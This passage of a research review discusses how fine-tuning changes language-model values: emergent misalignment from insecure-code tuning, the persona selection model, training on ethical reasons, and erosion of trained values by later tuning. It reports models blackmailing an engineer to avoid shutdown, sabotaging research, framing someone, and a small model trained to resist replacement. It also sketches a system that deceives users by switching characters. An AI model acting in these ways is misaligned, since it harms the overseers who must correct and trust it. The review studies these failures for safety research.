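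They attribute the smaller shifts to standard preference data, in which the better and worse responses usually take the same stance and differ in tone or length. To test this, they had a model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 requests. When they labelled the supportive responses as better, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the labels, DPO raised opposition by 0.46. The corresponding changes were 0.15 and 0.02 for SimPO, and 0.00 and 0.08 for PPO.

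Bhatia and colleagues attribute these differences to the methods' formulas, but they ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of the other two methods, which could explain much of its larger effect. Their results on abortion also conflict with their argument that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance it rarely took before. DPO raised support by 0.84 or opposition by 0.90, depending on the labels. The neutral share fell by about 0.85 in both cases, so the model had rarely taken a side before. Preference training can override the opinions that instruction tuning leaves, provided the paired responses disagree.

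Google's Gemini, a commercial model, shows some evidence of the same pattern. De la Fuente and Conmy cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and others, who found that many of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised tuning rather than from later reinforcement learning.

### Emergent misalignment

Tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code. The tuned model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions that weren't about code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. GPT-4o was already a finished chat model, so this is an effect of further supervised tuning.

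The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned.

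In the most informative control, the responses still contained insecure code, but the user asked for it for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared. Since the responses were nearly identical, learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause. It seems to matter whether the request makes the code an appropriate answer.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used the opposite control, keeping the requests but replacing the bad responses with good ones. They tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, 12 of which had such a control. The control models showed almost no misalignment, so tuning on the same subject and format isn't enough to cause it.

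Other researchers have produced the effect with wrong advice on many subjects, with reinforcement learning, and even with data in which every example looks harmless. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports one of the larger effects. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

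These percentages are hard to compare between studies. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which the rate changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers, or when the threshold moved. A model that has become less capable can also look misaligned. Their own benchmark measures coherence and general ability separately, and leaves out questions on the subject of the tuning data. For example, it doesn't test a model tuned on insecure code with requests for malware.

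The researchers also replaced the single score with eight, for behaviours such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate had very different scores across the eight. Some of those differences may be chance, because the researchers tuned each model only once on each dataset. But earlier work on GPT-4o also found that insecure code and wrong advice had different effects. Insecure code led more to seeking control and violating privacy, while wrong advice led more to directly harmful recommendations.

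Ordinary further tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which Domingues and colleagues treat as a related but separate problem.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

When Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on poems or recipes alone, the models still gave fairly ordinary answers to other requests, so the effects of narrow tuning don't always spread. Nadaf compares two explanations for why the effects of tuning on bad advice do. One is that the training data serves as evidence about who is writing. Someone who writes fluent but dangerous medical advice is probably reckless, and would answer other questions badly too. The other is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour, with no inference about an author.

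Nadaf looked for a representation of the author by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since only the description changed, any difference in the model's internal states had to come from it. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, these sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average between subject areas, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

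Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's states throughout a narrow tuning run. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, with no tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the directions can cause misaligned answers, but weaker evidence about why the effects of narrow tuning spread. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so that behaviour could not have spread. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a chat model, so they may come from either pretraining or tuning.

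The control with the security course didn't work as expected in this model either. After tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after tuning on the same code with an educational purpose. A more sensitive measure did show a difference in the expected direction. Nadaf took pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers to the same question and calculated how one training step would change the gap between their log-probabilities. A step on insecure code would shift the gap towards the misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the educational version. But a step on ordinary chat data would shift it further than either, so this measure can't simply indicate bad intent in the data.

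Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied across questions. They could partly predict how well the narrowly tuned model's answers would score from the internal states that each question produced before narrow tuning, in either the pretrained model or its chat version. How a model processes a question before narrow tuning evidently affects how far the effects of that tuning generalize.

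### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, generalize the explanation based on authors. To predict text written by and about many people, a model has to learn how different kinds of people write and act. Marks and colleagues call these learned characters personas, some of which are fictional people or fictional AI systems. In their account, later training selects one persona, the assistant, and refines it, and a chatbot's answers are predictions of what this character would write. They say the idea isn't new and that they are naming it and collecting the evidence.

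The theory says how a training example should generalise. One asks what sort of character would give this response to this request, and expects training to make the assistant more like that character. A strict version treats tuning as Bayesian updating. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.98 to the assistant being a helpful programmer and 0.02 to its being a saboteur. The helpful programmer writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the saboteur is

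0.02 × 0.50 / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.505

After a second independent example, the probability of the saboteur is 0.98. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the probability of the saboteur would stay at 0.02. This is the theory's explanation for Betley and colleagues' control. Developers also use the effect deliberately by changing training requests to include the unwanted behaviour, which makes that behaviour weaker evidence about the assistant's character.

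The same arithmetic shows why the strict version is probably wrong. After 6,000 examples, strict updating would make the saboteur practically certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time, even on the selected questions. If the saboteur is assumed to behave normally most of the time, the theory predicts much less. Marks and colleagues also consider strict updating too strong.

### Evidence for a learned character

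Some of the evidence comes from other odd cases of generalisation. A model tuned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a writer from the 19th century might. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

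Marks and colleagues also point to answers that make little sense for software but would suit a human character. Asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. These examples show that human text influences the answers, but that would be true under almost any theory of a model trained on human text.

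Researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that became more active when tuning caused emergent misalignment. Strengthening the feature increased misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The narrow tuning had apparently strengthened a feature the model already used to predict what such people say.

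Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar link for the ordinary assistant. They identified a direction in models' internal states that they called the assistant axis. The assistant lies near one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. Pushing the states towards the other end made models stop presenting themselves as AI assistants, and some emotional conversations moved the states that way without any intervention. The same axis exists in the pretrained versions of these models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble an assistant.

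The axis in the base models is probably the best evidence that tuning selects a character instead of building one. It is consistent with Galichin and colleagues' finding that the features that control refusal largely exist before tuning but are active on different text. But the pretraining data of recent base models often includes chatbot conversations or instruction data, and the models could have learned part of the axis from those. Looking for the axis in a base model trained only on text from before chatbots would be a cleaner test.

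### Limits and rival explanations

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They acknowledge that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would tend to find evidence of reuse even if tuning had added a lot. They also cite the crosscoder studies, which found a small share of features specific to chat models.

One experiment suggests that tuning changes more than the assistant's lines. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model had to continue the user's text, so the assistant's preferences shouldn't have mattered, but it wrote that the coin landed on the probability problem 88% of the time and on the harmful request 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model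 mostly gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

The theory is also hard to refute. Under the theory, a model acts like a person because it is portraying a character. When it makes a mistake that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is portraying the character badly. They accept that behaviour very different from any human or fictional character would be evidence against them, but it isn't clear which behaviour would qualify, since the model's limited ability could explain that too.

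The main rival explanations differ over whether anything besides the character pursues goals. In one extreme view, named after the shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, the model has its own goals and only plays the assistant. In the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. What tuned models write outside a conversation is hard to reconcile with a strong shoggoth view. For example, when a request for a poem about cats was given to Claude Opus 4.6 without chat formatting, the model continued the text as part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might.

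Between these extremes, tuning might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest, but the system as a whole would deceive the user, and someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

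The model might instead play a character who in turn produces the assistant, such as an actor playing the assistant or an author whose story requires a helpful assistant to turn bad later. Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence is enough to choose between these views. Their evidence also comes mostly from models that had been through every training stage, so we can't tell from it how much of the assistant's character comes from instruction tuning.

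### Training on reasons

If tuning works by indicating what kind of character would give the example responses, a model should apply a value more broadly when those responses explain their reasons than when they only show the right action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct misconduct by its Claude 4 models in fictional test scenarios, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate across those three kinds of misconduct after different kinds of supervised tuning.

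| Tuning data | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The researchers wanted more ethical reasoning in the responses, so they generated the data with added instructions, such as to act transparently and oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. Both versions of the data excluded responses in which the assistant misbehaved. The large difference in their results means that a model can learn little from examples of good conduct, even when they closely resemble the test.

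The advice data is a stronger test of generalisation because the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the test the assistant has to act. Training on this data also improved results on a broader set of alignment tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

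These results don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The unrevised advice presumably contained reasons too, so the content and quality of the reasoning must matter a great deal. A better comparison would keep the recommended action and level of detail the same and vary only the reasons.

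Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct without demonstrations. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, then on a general set of conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Both results fit the persona selection model, under which the documents change what the language model predicts about AI characters and the name affects which character it plays.

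### Reasons in smaller models

De la Fuente and Conmy came closer to the controlled comparison, using Qwen3.5-4B and the same two traits as in their test of on-model and off-model text. Their boxed-answer experiment was a simpler version of the same idea. For animal welfare, they tuned the model on GPT-4.1's responses to practical questions or on its more explicit rewrites, which gave moral reasons. For the control, GPT-4.1 kept the recommendation from each rewrite but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones. For a question about whether to kill a harmless spider, both the rewrite and the control recommend moving it outside. The reason in the rewrite is that spiders may be able to have experiences that matter morally, while the reason in the control is that moving the spider avoids a mess.

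On 200 new prompts, the models trained on moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than the control or the original model did. They didn't bring up animals in answers about programming, so the training hadn't taught them to mention animals everywhere.

However, the judge scored how much concern for animals each response expressed, and such expressions had been deliberately removed from the control data. A model trained to talk about suffering will score higher even if its recommendations are no kinder. To test whether the reasons made the value generalize further, one could remove the explanations from the new responses and score only the recommendations.

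In a self-preservation test, De la Fuente and Conmy trained the same small model to argue for its own continued operation, then tested it in 36 simulated conversations about shutdown or replacement. Training on responses with the most explicit first-person reasons produced the strongest resistance. In one conversation, the model played a university help-desk assistant and kept recommending that the university leave it running during a system change, although the user had repeatedly asked only for a short incident note.

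The control responses in this test still gave reasons to keep the system running, namely lost context and disruption. The test therefore compares personal reasons with practical ones and can't show what happens without any reasons, as De la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge. Together, the two tests show that the kind of reason in the training data affects how strongly a model expresses a trait in new situations. They are weaker evidence that reasons work better than examples alone.

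### Later tuning can erase a trained value

A model may apply a value in new situations and still lose it with more training. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this with versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on Claude's responses about the philosophy of impermanence. That training was meant to reduce self-interested misconduct, which they measured in fictional scenarios where the model could let someone die or copy itself elsewhere. They then tuned the models on ordinary requests unrelated to the philosophy, with Qwen's own answers.

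The misconduct came back, and at its worst point the model with supervised tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen model. A version trained on documents about the philosophy before the supervised tuning lost 39%. For example, if the original training had cut misconduct from 40% to 10%, these losses would raise it to about 36% and 22%. De la Fuente and Conmy ran each test only once, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain.

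General ability recovered during the same tuning, so a developer who checked only benchmark scores would have seen an improvement. The average misconduct rate was 4% when Qwen's own answers were mixed into the philosophy data from the start, compared with 41% in an older run that added them afterwards.

Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with this. But they used training environments aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce the same values. The ordinary requests in the Qwen experiment gave the model no practice in applying the philosophy. The Qwen training responses had also included reasoning from the philosophy, so including reasons in the responses wasn't enough to protect the behaviour. The documents seem to have helped more. A natural next test would be to train Anthropic's document-trained models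 on unrelated tasks for a long time.
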